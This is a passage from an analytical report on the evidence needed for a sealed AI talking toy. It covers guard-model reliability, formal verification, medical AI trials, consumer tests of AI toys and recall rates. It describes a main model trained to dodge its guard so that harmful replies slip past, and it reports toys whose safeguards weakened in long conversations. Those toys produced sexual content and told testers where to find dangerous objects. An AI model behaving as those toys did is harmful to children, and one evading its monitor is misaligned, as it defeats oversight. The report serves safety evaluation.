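Suppose that the toy's main model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 exchanges and that its guard misses 10% of harmful replies. The rate of harmful replies that reach a child is

10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵,

or 29,200 over the fleet's life instead of 292,000. This holds only if the two err independently, so that the guard is no worse at spotting this model's harmful replies than those in the test that produced the 10% figure. If both models misunderstand the same childish phrases, the guard could miss half of them, and 146,000 harmful replies would get through. In the worst case it would miss them all and the rate would stay at 10⁻⁴.

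Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that two components fail independently, but they think it is possible to justify modest confidence in that independence.

The maker can avoid the assumption by measuring the guard on harmful replies from the toy's own model. At one harmful reply per 10,000 exchanges, collecting 300 would take about three million replies and a reliable way to find the harmful ones without the guard. If the guard missed 30 of the 300, its true miss rate would probably be between 7% and 14%. Importance sampling could supply examples faster, as long as the maker corrected for the altered mix of replies.

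Training can destroy independence as well. A maker might fine-tune the main model to avoid replies that the guard blocks, so that users are interrupted less often. If this worked perfectly, the model's rate of harmful replies would fall from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, but the guard would miss all the remaining ones. Multiplying the new rate by the guard's original miss rate of 0.1 would therefore give an estimate ten times too low.

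False alarms are far more common than real ones, even with a good guard. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a child with 40 exchanges a day gets a needless interruption about once every two and a half days. Across the fleet, the guard would block about 263,000 harmful replies and 29 million harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 110 would be real. Making the guard less sensitive would reduce interruptions but let more harmful replies through. The maker therefore has to write the fallback mainly for children who have said nothing worrying, but it must also suit the few who have.

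### When silence is harmful

Some of those few children will be reporting an emergency. For them, silence and "Let's talk about something else!" are both poor fallbacks. A false alarm can also do serious harm. If the model correctly tells a child not to eat any more tablets and to fetch an adult, the guard may block the answer because it mentions an overdose.

If one child in 50 tells the toy about an emergency at some point, there would be 2,000 reports. By the earlier rough estimates for "I swallowed a battery", a toy using the large Whisper model would miss about 1,370 of them, and one using the recogniser fine-tuned on children's speech would miss about 340. The number of reports is a guess, but a fallback that works only when the toy recognises an emergency will fail many of the children who need it.

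The safer design is a default phrase that is useful even when the toy cannot interpret what the child said, such as "I can't help with that. If someone is hurt or feels ill, get a grown-up now." Hearing this once every two and a half days would be a little odd but tolerable. With the untuned model's 14 false alarms a day, children would soon stop listening to it.

The toy can't telephone anyone, but like an ordinary smoke alarm, it can make a loud noise, which may bring an adult if one is within earshot. The false-alarm rate would have to be very low. If one exchange in 10,000 set off the siren by mistake, 400 toys would sound it every day, and some parents would take out the batteries. Many children would also learn which words set it off.

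The toy should never claim to be getting help. Limiting it to recorded phrases can guarantee this, whereas a language model playing a kind rabbit might well say that somebody is on the way. It is harder to choose a response for a child who says that an adult at home is hurting them, because a siren or a loud reply could alert that adult. A quiet suggestion to tell a teacher or another trusted adult is probably better, though the toy may not be able to distinguish a report of abuse from a report of a grazed knee.

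A child who is used to getting answers from a toy may tell the toy about an emergency instead of telling an adult, or take its reply as a sign that everything is all right. An ordinary plush rabbit can't help in an emergency either, and nobody calls it unsafe for that reason, but it doesn't give answers that a child could come to rely on. It is hard to guess how often children would make these mistakes. The maker could investigate before release by watching children act out emergencies with the toy and recording whether they go to an adult afterwards.

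### What formal verification can prove

Testing checks examples, whereas formal verification proves that a statement is true of every input in a defined range. For neural networks, the usual method is to calculate limits on what each layer can produce. Take a tiny network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, which computes

*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

Suppose a verifier has to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each term is between 0 and 1, so a first calculation shows only that *y* is at most 2. The verifier then splits the range of *x* at zero. If *x* is positive, the second term is zero, and if *x* is negative, the first term is zero. In both cases *y* is at most 1, which proves the claim. In larger networks each such term may need its own split, so 300 of them could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Much of the skill in verification is avoiding most of these splits.

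An annual competition tests verifiers on problems of this kind. Each problem gives a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit, and the verifier must either prove that the condition holds for the whole range or find an input that breaks it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the condition in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

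One set of problems uses 45 networks with 300 neurons each, designed to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can specify exactly what a safe output is. An image network at the other extreme has 138 million weights, but the questions about it concern small changes to the pixels of particular images.

Verifiers are software and can be wrong. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such result, and the runner-up, whose developers wrote it with an AI coding tool, gave none. The paper also describes a set of problems designed to expose these errors. Every problem had a hidden counterexample, so any claimed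 proof probably meant a bug in the verifier. A maker that relied on a proof would be wise to run at least two verifiers. It would also have to verify the network as the toy runs it, because rounding can change a result that is close to the limit.

The language problems in the competition are much simpler than a conversation. They use two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights. One identifies questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other identifies medical queries. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 30-dimensional space. The researchers reword a sentence in many ways, draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points, and use the verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the same correct answer everywhere in the box.

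One suggestion is to use verified classifiers as filters for larger systems, and a toy could use one to recognise emergencies. The proof would cover every point in the box, but a box drawn around rewordings of "I swallowed a battery" might not contain "the shiny coin is in my tummy". The proof also doesn't cover the separate language model or the speech recogniser, so either could map a child's words to the wrong point.

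No comparable proof exists for a language model's conversation, partly because language models are so large. The competition includes two image networks that use the same transformer design as language models, but these were simplified to make them easier to verify and have about 70,000 weights each. A toy's model with a billion weights would have more than 13,000 times as many. Researchers are working on this, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint on verifying large GPT models.

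The range of inputs is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, and a small change in wording can completely change the meaning. A verifier that could handle all of them would still need an exact definition of a harmful reply. A maker could prove that the toy never says a word on a banned list, but this would not rule out harmful replies made of ordinary words, such as "Yes, eat them all".

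The simple controller around the model is much easier to verify. Suppose it has six modes (such as listening, speaking and locked), counts alarms from zero to three, and times a 20-minute session in seconds. That makes 6 × 4 × 1,200 = 28,800 combinations, and a computer can check them all. The maker could prove that the speaker never plays a generated reply without the guard's approval, that every session ends on time, and that a locked toy plays only recorded phrases.

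*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes the same distinction in a system that checks AI agents' proposed changes to cloud services. Software can strictly enforce the rule that a change needs approval, but the approval is correct only with some probability. The proof for a toy would apply only to the controller's design. A badly soldered switch could still leave the speaker on, so the maker would also have to test the finished circuit.

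## Trials of locked medical devices that act without a clinician

Nobody can prove that a toy's conversation is safe, so the maker has to rely on trials, and medicine offers the best examples. The eye test IDx-DR and public defibrillators both act on a locked algorithm's decision without an expert checking it. Each does one narrow task within a system of care or maintenance that a sealed toy lacks. An eye clinic sees the patients IDx-DR refers, and somebody replaces a defibrillator's battery.

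### The trial behind the first autonomous diagnosis

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but early treatment usually works. IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, analyses two photographs of each eye and gives one of three results: more than mild disease, no more than mild disease, or images too poor to judge. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

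*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study that supported the decision. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no known eye disease. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these without seeing the algorithm's output.

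The developer, IDx, paid for the trial, so the design limited the company's influence over it. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient enrolled, held the results, and gave IDx no access to either until the data were final. IDx had also set the statistical thresholds in advance, with advice from the FDA. The trial would succeed only if it ruled out a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected) below 75% and a specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) below 77.5%.

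| Measure | Level to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The system detected 173 of 198 patients with disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it. The specificity in the table is slightly higher than the raw figure because it is corrected for a mid-trial search for patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, who were more likely to have the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues say that the system exceeded both targets, but for sensitivity only the central estimate did, because the interval extends below 85%.

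The software gave no result for 33 (about 4%) of the 852 patients whom the experts could grade. Ten of the 33 had the disease, and counting them as misses lowers sensitivity to 83%. But under the label, clinics should retest or refer anyone without a result, and if they do, 183 of the 208 diseased patients (88%) reach a specialist. Another 40 patients had no expert grading. Even if the algorithm was wrong about all of them, sensitivity would be 80.7%, above the 75% limit.

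An almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point drop to the better reference pictures, the novice photographers and a less selective choice of patients. A toy maker should expect a similar drop when going from typed tests to children talking in a kitchen.

The evidence for subgroups is weaker than for the overall result. Age, sex, race and ethnicity had no significant effect on sensitivity. However, if the disease was equally common in every group, only about 56 of the 198 cases were Black patients, so the margin of error for sensitivity in that group is about nine percentage points either way. The analysis included 12 Asian patients, of whom probably about three had the disease. Black patients made up 28% of those analysed but 47% of those left out for lack of a grading or a result. The paper reports no significant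 difference by race between those analysed and those left out, but a simple test of the two shares would find one.

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), a copy of the FDA's decision summary, adds a test of consistency. Three operators using two cameras photographed 24 patients ten times each. For 23 patients, every usable set of images gave the same output, and for the other, one output in ten differed. A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same image, but its output can differ between photographs of the same eye because no two are identical. A toy maker should likewise test repeated recordings of the same question, even with greedy decoding.

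### How the eye test performed in ordinary use

The share of patients without a result has been much higher outside the trial. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, used IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes hospital. A third got no result, because staff could not take the full set of photographs for 133 patients and the software rejected the images of another 438. Sensitivity was 90.2% among patients who got a result, but 52.7% among all patients.

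In the lower figure, every missing result counts as a missed case. The study counted 313 patients with more than mild disease, and the software detected 165, missed 18 and gave no result for 130. If everyone without a result saw a specialist, 295 of the 313 (94%) would get the examination they needed. But the hospital would have to refer 900 of its 1,716 patients, 571 of them only because the software gave no result, so a device that often gives no result can be safe without saving much work.

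The main reason for the difference is probably that the German staff never used drops to widen the pupils, whereas 24% of the trial's patients needed them to get a result. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers 875 patients at the same hospital over an overlapping period, so its results are not independent confirmation. In that study, 37% of patients got no result, rising to 68% among those with pupils narrower than three millimetres. Practice also mattered, with one medical student's share of unusable images falling from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rising to 19% after a break of more than six months.

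In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, 209 of 1,350 patients (15%) had images too poor for the device to give a result. The no-result rate of this one product has ranged from 4% to 37%, depending on who used it and how. A toy maker who used a well-controlled trial to estimate how often children would hear the default phrase could be wrong by a similar factor.

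A referral also has to lead to an examination. *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Galindez, Wang and colleagues) found that 29.8% of patients with a positive result at a New Orleans hospital missed their eye appointment. Johns Hopkins clinics refer patients after a positive result or no result, and *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026) links the programme to more visits to eye specialists by patients at risk. A toy that tells a child to fetch an adult has no appointment system, and its maker would never learn how many children did so.

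Of these devices, the closest to a sealed product is a camera used in Liberia that analyses images offline. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* reports a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 99.7% among people with at least one usable image. So a medical AI device can work well without a connection, although this one was used with trained staff present and may accept updates.

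### Defibrillators and the person holding the pads

An automated external defibrillator reads the heart's electrical signal through two pads on the chest and decides whether to advise a shock. The person using it may have no medical training and has no way to check the decision. A shock can stop some dangerously fast rhythms and ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. It doesn't help a heart with no electrical activity (asystole), and it could endanger someone whose heart is beating normally.

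In 1997 the American Heart Association published performance goals for each heart rhythm, along with minimum numbers of test recordings and lower confidence limits. Researchers still use the performance goals, for example in *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* and *Deep Learning Strategy for Sliding ECG Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

| Rhythm | Correct advice | Goal | Minimum recordings | Lower limit (90%, one-sided) |
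|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | 200 | 87% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | Over 75% | 50 | 67% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 100 | 97% |
| Asystole | No shock | Over 95% | 100 | 92% |
| Other rhythms that need no shock | No shock | Over 95% | 30 | 88% |

For example, if a device correctly advises a shock for 180 of 200 recordings of fibrillation, its measured sensitivity is 90%, and its true sensitivity is above about 87% with 90% confidence.

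The goals are strictest where a mistake would hurt somebody who didn't need treatment. *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* explains that a wrong shock could itself cause cardiac arrest, while a missed shock delays treatment and lowers the chance of survival. A toy maker could similarly set limits by subject, with a much stricter one for medicines than for dinosaurs. For a few intermediate rhythms, such as very weak fibrillation, the benefit of a shock is uncertain, so manufacturers report what the device does without having to meet a goal. A toy maker could do the same for replies on which reasonable parents disagree, such as ghost stories.

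*Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* tested one family of devices on recordings from real cardiac arrests. Sensitivity was 94.9% and specificity at least 99.3%, with lower limits of 93.7% and 99%. The first stage of the analysis, which runs while a rescuer is giving chest compressions, correctly withheld a shock in only 86.5% of cases of asystole. This was below the 95% goal, though the device as a whole met the standard.

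Chest compressions disturb the signal, so pausing them can improve detection. In *Deep Learning Strategy*, an algorithm that used five-second recordings detected 87.8% of fibrillation without a pause in compressions and 95.8% with a pause of two to three seconds. Similarly, a toy in a noisy room could ask the child to repeat what they said before it answers. But waiting has drawbacks in both cases, since a patient in cardiac arrest needs compressions and a child may give up.

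The hardware around the algorithm has a worse record, and a defibrillator that can't charge is useless even when its algorithm correctly decides to shock. When the FDA tightened its approval rules for defibrillators in 2015, it had received about 72,000 failure reports since 2005, and manufacturers had carried out 111 recalls covering more than two million devices. According to the agency, many of the problems came from design and manufacturing, including poor control of parts bought from suppliers. A report doesn't prove that a device caused a death, and the totals don't fully separate hardware faults from software faults.

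Defibrillators run self-tests and show a warning if one fails, and a responsible owner checks for the warning and replaces old pads and batteries. A household is unlikely to inspect a plush rabbit every month. The maker therefore needs to test how the toy behaves as its parts age, including with a weak battery and a microphone full of fluff. Otherwise a toy that passed every test when new could mishear children a year later.

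### Approving changes in advance

IDx-DR is locked, but its maker can still change the software. The clinic's computer sends the photographs to the maker's servers for analysis. The FDA's 2018 decision included a protocol specifying how large a software change would require a new submission. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022) describes a later version, which had a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1% when the maker tested it on data from the original trial. When the maker switched to a handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye, it ran a new trial at eight clinics, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

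The FDA has since extended this approach through the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on them for AI devices two years later.

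RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory specialists, calls the range of permitted changes a change envelope. In one example, a hospital uses an AI system that predicts sepsis. If the hospital starts recording two more blood measurements that the manufacturer has already shown to work, it can retrain the system to use them. But software authorised to detect one kind of dementia can't start detecting another without a new assessment.

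In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) criticises the FDA's move towards oversight after sale, arguing that the agency has used the difficulty of evaluating AI as a reason to rely less on tests before sale and more on monitoring afterwards. The FDA has approved more than 1,200 AI devices, 96% of them through a route based on similarity to an existing product. Kim considers this route unsuitable for machine learning. Kim also quotes FDA guidance from 2015 that supports using controls after sale to reduce the data collected before it.

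Whatever its merits for connected devices, that trade doesn't justify accepting less evidence for a sealed device, because the maker can't monitor the device and could apply a change plan only to later batches. A sealed device should therefore meet a higher standard before release than an otherwise identical device that can be updated.

These medical rules do not cover toys, but a toy maker would still benefit from writing a change plan. The plan might include new slang, a revised emergency number and a fix for any phrase that defeats the safeguards. A connected toy could receive these changes as updates, but a sealed toy would keep its faults for as long as it is used, so its maker has to deal with each one before sale, through the model's training, the fallback or a shorter working life.

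### Running a similar trial for a toy

The software that recognises emergencies is the part of the toy most like IDx-DR. It could output "emergency", "no emergency" or "unable to tell". Children of the intended ages could act out scripted reports to finished toys in ordinary rooms, and researchers would know from the script what each child meant. An outside firm could hold the final build, as in the IDx-DR trial, so that the maker could not adjust it after seeing early results.

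The maker would set its limits first. It might require 95% confidence that the toy recognises more than 90% of emergencies in every age group. With 300 reports from each group, the toy could miss 15 and still pass, because the lower confidence limit would be about 92%. With 30 reports, a single miss would make it fail. A maker that wanted separate results for accents or speech difficulties would also need to recruit enough children from each of those groups.

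Performance limits set before a trial are useful because they can make a respectable result count as a failure. Innolitics lists results for another retinal test, which needed a lower confidence limit of at least 87% for specificity. It reached 88.2% with one image per eye but only 85.2% with two. (The table was extracted by machine from an FDA summary, so the figures may contain errors.) Without the preset limit, the developer could easily have presented 85.2% as a success. Later developers have also run trials before release. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with more than 1,200 patients in total.

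Choosing the limit is harder. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* found no universally accepted threshold even for eye tests, which many teams have studied for years. Missing one case in eight was justifiable for IDx-DR because the alternative was often worse. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, and in earlier studies ophthalmologists detected 33% to 73% of cases by examining the retina directly. The alternative to a talking toy is an ordinary toy, which gives no wrong advice about tablets, so parents and regulators are likely to tolerate far fewer errors from a talking toy.

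### Why open conversation needs different evidence

A trial of the emergency detector would not test the rest of the toy's conversation. IDx-DR has three possible outputs and a defibrillator has two, and experts can usually say which is correct. A toy can produce an enormous number of replies, many of them acceptable, and no reading centre exists to grade them.

Even for a narrow task, the results of expert grading can depend heavily on the criteria used. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity for the same patients was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. Judges of a toy's replies have no established criteria, so the measured failure rate could vary even more with their instructions.

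Defibrillators are also used far less often than the toys. A defibrillator that makes no mistakes on 100 recordings of normal rhythm has an error rate below about 2.3%, with 90% confidence. That is useful evidence for a device that most owners will rarely or never use on a patient. The same bound would allow about 67 million harmful replies across the toy fleet's 2.92 billion exchanges.

The FDA argues in its summary that a later screening could catch a missed case because eye disease usually progresses slowly. The consistency test suggests that repeating the screening immediately would often give the same result, so a later screening would help mainly because the disease had become easier to see. There may be no second chance when a child asks an AI device whether the sweets in the bathroom are safe to eat, because the child may act on the first reply.

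The software also reads each patient's photograph independently of the others, whereas a toy's replies depend on what came before. Researchers could include long conversations in a trial, but a representative sample would be harder to collect than photographs of the next 900 patients. The maker could reasonably use a medical-style trial for the emergency detector, but would still need the much larger tests of rare outputs for everything else the toy says.

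## Independent tests of AI toys bought in shops

Consumer groups and journalists have bought AI toys and talked to them, which is the closest thing to a field trial of talking toys. They have tested only about a dozen products, all connected, and the testers were adults trying to provoke bad answers. Their results therefore show what kinds of failure to look for in a sealed toy, but not how often a child would encounter them.

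### PIRG's first tests

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested AI toys for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. They bought four toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth could not hold an internet connection. Two of the three let the testers set the child's age, and they chose five. They asked the toys where to find dangerous household objects and raised subjects such as sex, drugs, violence and religion. Some conversations were brief, and others lasted ten minutes to an hour.

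| Toy | Maker's stated ages | Dangerous objects it helped to find | Mature subjects in long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok, a plush rocket | 3–12 | Plastic bags | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3, a small robot | 5–10 | Plastic bags, matches | Could not hold a long conversation |
| FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear | None | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Became sexually explicit |

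All three toys usually avoided mature subjects in short conversations, but Kumma's safeguards failed in longer ones. One conversation began with the cartoon *Peppa Pig* and ideas for a date. When a researcher mentioned "kink", Kumma listed several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations, it brought up sexual role play that the researchers had not mentioned.

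Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask such questions. But a tester who asked Kumma one question at a time would have thought it much safer than it was. Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o model by default. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and laboratory tests of other models have found the same.

Miko 3 did not drift in this way, apparently because it usually kept no memory of earlier prompts. This is some evidence for clearing a sealed toy's memory often, although Miko 3 had other safeguards. The robot also sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and started describing the game.

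The researchers gave no scores and did not count their questions. They describe the results as a sample because the toys answered the same question differently at different times, so a good result is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/*n* rule, a toy that answered 50 questions safely could still fail on up to 6% of similar questions. Murray and colleagues also cite a New York Times article about another Curio toy that told an adult where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns when questioned more aggressively.

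### Later tests

PIRG tested more toys in December 2025, including the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which is for children aged three and over. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that the Bunny took 20 minutes to reach sexual subjects, compared with ten for Kumma. NBC News journalists also asked five toys about physical safety, privacy and sex. They report in *AI kids' toys talk about sex* that Miiloo, also for children aged three and over, explained how to light a match and sharpen a knife.

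For its 2026 report, PIRG tested seven toys. All seven gave some information about where to find dangerous objects, and two gave instructions for lighting a match, according to CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*. The Alilo bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda also discussed sex. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes, and the Panda's after 30 to 40.

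Unlike the other toys, the Panda could resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards. A young child could therefore continue a conversation that an older sibling had started. A sealed toy with this kind of memory would be worse, because nobody could clear the memory from a server.

A child who has 40 ten-second exchanges a day with the invented toy talks to it for about seven minutes. One day's conversation would rarely last 30 minutes, but a toy that remembered everything would accumulate 30 minutes of conversation within a week. The researchers' persistence probably weakened the Panda's safeguards as much as the length of the conversation did, so ordinary play might never have the same effect. Even so, a sealed toy should erase its memory of conversations whenever somebody switches it off, and testers should check that it does.

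Some makers have used their ability to correct toys after sale much better than others. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026) reports improvements in Kumma and Miko 3. Parents can now turn off Miko 3's chatbot and keep its stories and games. The maker of an otherwise sealed toy could offer the same option with a physical switch, but would have to build it in before sale.

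The Alilo bunny, however, failed PIRG's tests in both years. In December 2025 Alilo told NBC News that the toy had several layers of safeguards and that it was reviewing PIRG's findings in detail. Either the review led to no effective change or PIRG's researchers got past the new safeguards. On this fault, the bunny's owners were little better off than if they had bought a toy that could not be corrected after sale.

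### The claim that 27% of replies were inappropriate

For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Miko 3, Curio's Grem and a plush toy called Bondu. Its researchers set up accounts for children aged 6 to 13, asked scripted questions and played freely with the toys. They rated 27% of the toys' outputs as inappropriate for children, the only percentage from any of the tests in this section.

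The assessment does not give the number of outputs, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. It also does not report results separately for each of the three toys, or for scripted questions and free play. The examples of bad replies vary widely in severity. Bondu explained the cannabis slang "420" on an account for a six-year-old. A tester using an account for an eight-year-old told Miko 3 about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The robot suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe.

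Toy makers should not use the 27% from Common Sense Media's tests as an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, because the testers raised risky subjects on purpose, which probably inflated it. At that rate, a child who had 40 exchanges a day with a toy would hear about 11 inappropriate replies daily. Yet in the organisation's own poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had said anything inappropriate, while 33% were unsure. The organisation concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report. Parents surely miss a lot, but the two figures are not directly comparable, since the 27% is a share of replies and the 4% is a share of parents.

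The individual failures are more useful. A child could easily have the conversation about jumping, and a filter for forbidden words would not catch it because it contains none. Bondu responded well to a series of statements about self-harm and flagged them for a parent, but in the next exchange it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and flagged nothing. A tester pressed Miko 3's stop button twice during an unwanted song, and the robot resumed the song each time. This supports giving a sealed toy an off switch that physically cuts the power.

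Curio told Education Week (*‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, 2026) that using AI for children carries "a heightened responsibility" and that it had worked with an outside organisation on online safety. The makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not respond to the publication. Miko's chief executive had earlier told NBC News that the company's toys go through annual audits and certifications.

### How FoloToy corrected Kumma

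PIRG published its findings about Kumma on 13 November 2025. The next day, it announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy's access to its models, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). Around the same time, FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and its other AI toys.

The bear was back on sale about a week later. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes the pause as the company's own choice rather than a regulatory requirement. The company says it tightened the limits on what the bear could discuss and deployed the new safeguards through its "cloud-based control layer". *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that when PIRG tested Kumma again in December, the bear no longer explained how to light matches or talked about kinks.

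| Step | Correction channel | With a sealed bear |
|---|---|---|
| PIRG publishes its findings | None | The same, since testers could buy the bear in a shop |
| OpenAI suspends FoloToy's access | Remote shutdown of one supplier's models | No effect, because the model is inside the bear |
| FoloToy stops sales | None | Fewer new bears, but no change to those in homes |
| FoloToy changes its safeguards | Server-side change | Possible only in later batches |
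| Kumma returns to sale | None | A corrected batch goes on sale while faulty bears stay in use |
| PIRG tests Kumma again | None | Good results would apply only to the new batch |

Only two of the six steps used a correction channel, but they were the only ones that could change bears already in homes.

The server-side change seems to have had more effect than OpenAI's suspension. Kumma did not depend on OpenAI, because its owners could already choose models from other suppliers. It is unclear which model the bear used when it went back on sale. FoloToy's chief executive told NBC News in December that the company's toys ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-5, but OpenAI said FoloToy was still banned.

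A supplier can cut off a toy maker only if it knows who is using its models. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG applied to AI companies under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc." Most of the companies asked only for an email address, a credit card and agreement to their terms. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations, but the only suspension recorded here followed PIRG's report.

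The value of a quick repair also depends on when somebody finds the fault. If testers found a fault on the day the 100,000 hypothetical toys went into use, and the connected version got a complete repair within two weeks, the fault would affect about 2% of the fleet's exposure. If they found it a year later and the repair was just as quick, it would affect just over half. In the sealed version, the fault would affect all of the fleet's exposure unless owners stopped using their toys.

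Kumma's fault appeared after only about ten minutes of conversation, so FoloToy could have found it before release. Hour-long test conversations with the final build of a sealed toy would catch faults as obvious as this one, but not rare ones.

### Hidden changes and children's recordings

The connection that let FoloToy improve Kumma could also be used to make a toy worse without its owner knowing. FoloToy says its toys do not rely on any single model supplier by default, so a bear could get a new model overnight with no visible change. The model can greatly affect what a toy tells a child. When Kumma used a model from the French company Mistral, it gave PIRG's researchers especially detailed instructions for lighting a match.

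None of these tests found a toy that got worse after an update, although they were not designed to. But Kumma's behaviour changed so much within a month that PIRG's November results no longer applied to the bear on sale in December. A parent who bought a sealed toy second-hand could still rely on the test results for its version.

Privacy is a stronger argument for toys that work offline. Murray and colleagues found that Curio's Grok listened whenever it was on and sometimes joined in conversations between researchers. Curio says it promptly deletes the audio and keeps transcripts for 90 days, and it names four companies that may receive children's information. Miko's policy allows it to store biometric data, such as details of a child's face, for up to three years. The researchers found no policy explaining what FoloToy does with the data its toys collect.

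A toy can also mislead children about privacy. NBC News reports that Miko 3 told PIRG's testers it would not repeat what they said to anyone, although Miko's policy allows the company to share children's data with other firms. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the camera in a toy called Ropet Kamomo took pictures unexpectedly, even when the toy was in its mode for minors.

In Common Sense Media's poll of 1,004 parents of children aged eight or under, 42% wanted AI toys to save no data, and 19% would accept storage only on the device. The invented toy would satisfy both groups, but parents would lose some oversight. Curio's app shows parents full transcripts, which PIRG found reasonably accurate, while parents of a child with a sealed toy learn only what they overhear.

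A toy can be private without being sealed, however. It could process speech on its own chip, send nothing out, and still accept updates from the maker through a cable. Such a toy would protect children's recordings as well as a sealed one does, and the maker could repair a fault like Kumma's in every bear whose owner plugged it in.

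## Recall records and products whose makers stopped supporting them

When a sealed toy turns out to be faulty, its maker can only ask owners to stop using it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for toys and most household goods, counts any programme of repair, replacement or refund as a recall. Its records cover ordinary products such as strollers and pyjamas, but they are still fairly good evidence for a sealed toy, because owners have to hear about any recall, believe it and act on it. Parents may find a recall of a talking toy harder to believe, because most of them would be asked to give up a toy that seemed fine. At one harmful reply per million exchanges, at least 97% of the 100,000 hypothetical toys would never give one.

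### How many owners respond

The Commission presented data on 865 closed recall cases to companies and consumer groups in July 2017. The correction rate, which is the share of recalled units that companies report as repaired, replaced or refunded, was 65%. As Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, explains, this includes units still held by manufacturers, distributors and shops. Those are easy to recover, because the company knows where they are. For products already in consumers' hands the rate was below 10%, according to Kids In Danger, a child-safety charity whose director attended. (Williams gives the period as fiscal years 2014 to 2016, and the charity as 2013 to 2016.)

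In the workshop data, the rate was also about 6% for recalls announced by press release and about 50% when the company contacted buyers directly. Both figures almost certainly refer to units held by consumers, since no mixture of 6% and 50% could average 65%. A toy maker should therefore use these two figures for planning, not the 65%.

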